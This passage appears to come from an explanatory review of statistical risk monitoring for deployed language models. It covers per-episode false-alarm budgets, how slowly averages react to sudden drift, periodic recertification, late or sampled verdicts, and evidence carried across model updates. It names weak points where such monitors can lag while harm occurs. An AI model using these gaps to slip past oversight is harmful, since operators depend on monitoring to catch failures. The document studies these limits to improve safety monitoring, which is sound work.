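Because the monitor starts afresh in each episode, false alarms accumulate over a deployment. With a 5% limit per episode, an operator should expect up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 episodes. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing one error budget among the episodes, for example by halving the share each time. An alarm in the twentieth episode would then require evidence of about 21 million. With shares that shrink as 1/r² for episode r, it would require only about 13,000. Either schedule limits false alarms over the whole deployment but delays true ones.

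### When conditions change

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a monitor that stays valid however a model's risk drifts, even if an adversary controls the drift. But an anytime-valid statement about a long-run average can remain true and stop being useful when the risk changes suddenly, because an average over many past answers changes slowly. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers for a million answers and then starts failing once in 100, its average failure rate after another 1,000 answers is still only about 1.1 in 10,000.

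Some monitors are designed to detect increases in risk. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore changes in the inputs that don't make a model perform much worse, because each alarm may lead to costly retraining or human intervention. Its method compares the model's performance in use with its performance on data like the training data.

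Khosravi and Huo handle changing conditions by discarding all certificates and evidence at fixed intervals and starting again. They recommend intervals of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly. But recertifying a cut-off takes about 100 to 400 rounds. If it takes 400 rounds out of every 500, the system withholds all its answers 80% of the time. The guarantee still requires the safe cut-off to move very little within each interval.

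### When verdicts are late or missing

Monitoring also depends on finding out which actions were harmful. If verdicts are late, Khosravi and Huo's method queues the answers and updates the evidence when the verdicts arrive. This keeps the statistics valid, but harm can happen in the meantime. If the fleet's verdicts take 30 days and a fault raises the hazard to one in 100 million, there is a 95% chance of harm before the first verdict on the faulty actions arrives.

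If checking every answer costs too much, an operator can check a random sample and give each verdict more weight. Checking one answer in ten and counting each verdict ten times leaves the average unchanged, but certification takes about ten times as long. In Khosravi and Huo's test on mathematics problems, the first certificate came after an average of 70 answers with full checking and 705 with 10% checking. The number of runs with a violation rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20, which is above the failure probability of up to 20% that their theorem allows. The excess could be chance, but it is a poor result for a method meant to stay equally safe with fewer checks.

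The sample has to be random. If the operator checks only released answers, the method stays valid but can never certify a more permissive cut-off, because the sample provides no verdicts on withheld answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead combines a small number of true verdicts with a larger number of artificial ones.

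### When the model changes

A model update can make earlier evidence out of date. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with e-processes, avoids this problem by requiring the developer to commit to one version of the model before drawing the test questions. The result applies only to that version.

Khosravi and Huo carry evidence over from one version to the next. Each update must be complete before the next answer and may use only earlier data, so the bets stay fair. But certificates are permanent in the simplest form of their method, which is safe only if updates never make a certified cut-off unsafe. In their live test on mathematics problems, the estimated safe cut-off became stricter after three of the seven updates. They found no violations, but a larger shift could leave the system relying on a certificate that no longer holds.

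Restarting the test after every update avoids this but leaves little time to gather evidence. If a developer updates the fleet every week, each version takes about 70 million actions. A week without failures shows only that the version's average hazard was below about one in 23 million, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 300 days, during which the developer would release more than 40 newer versions.
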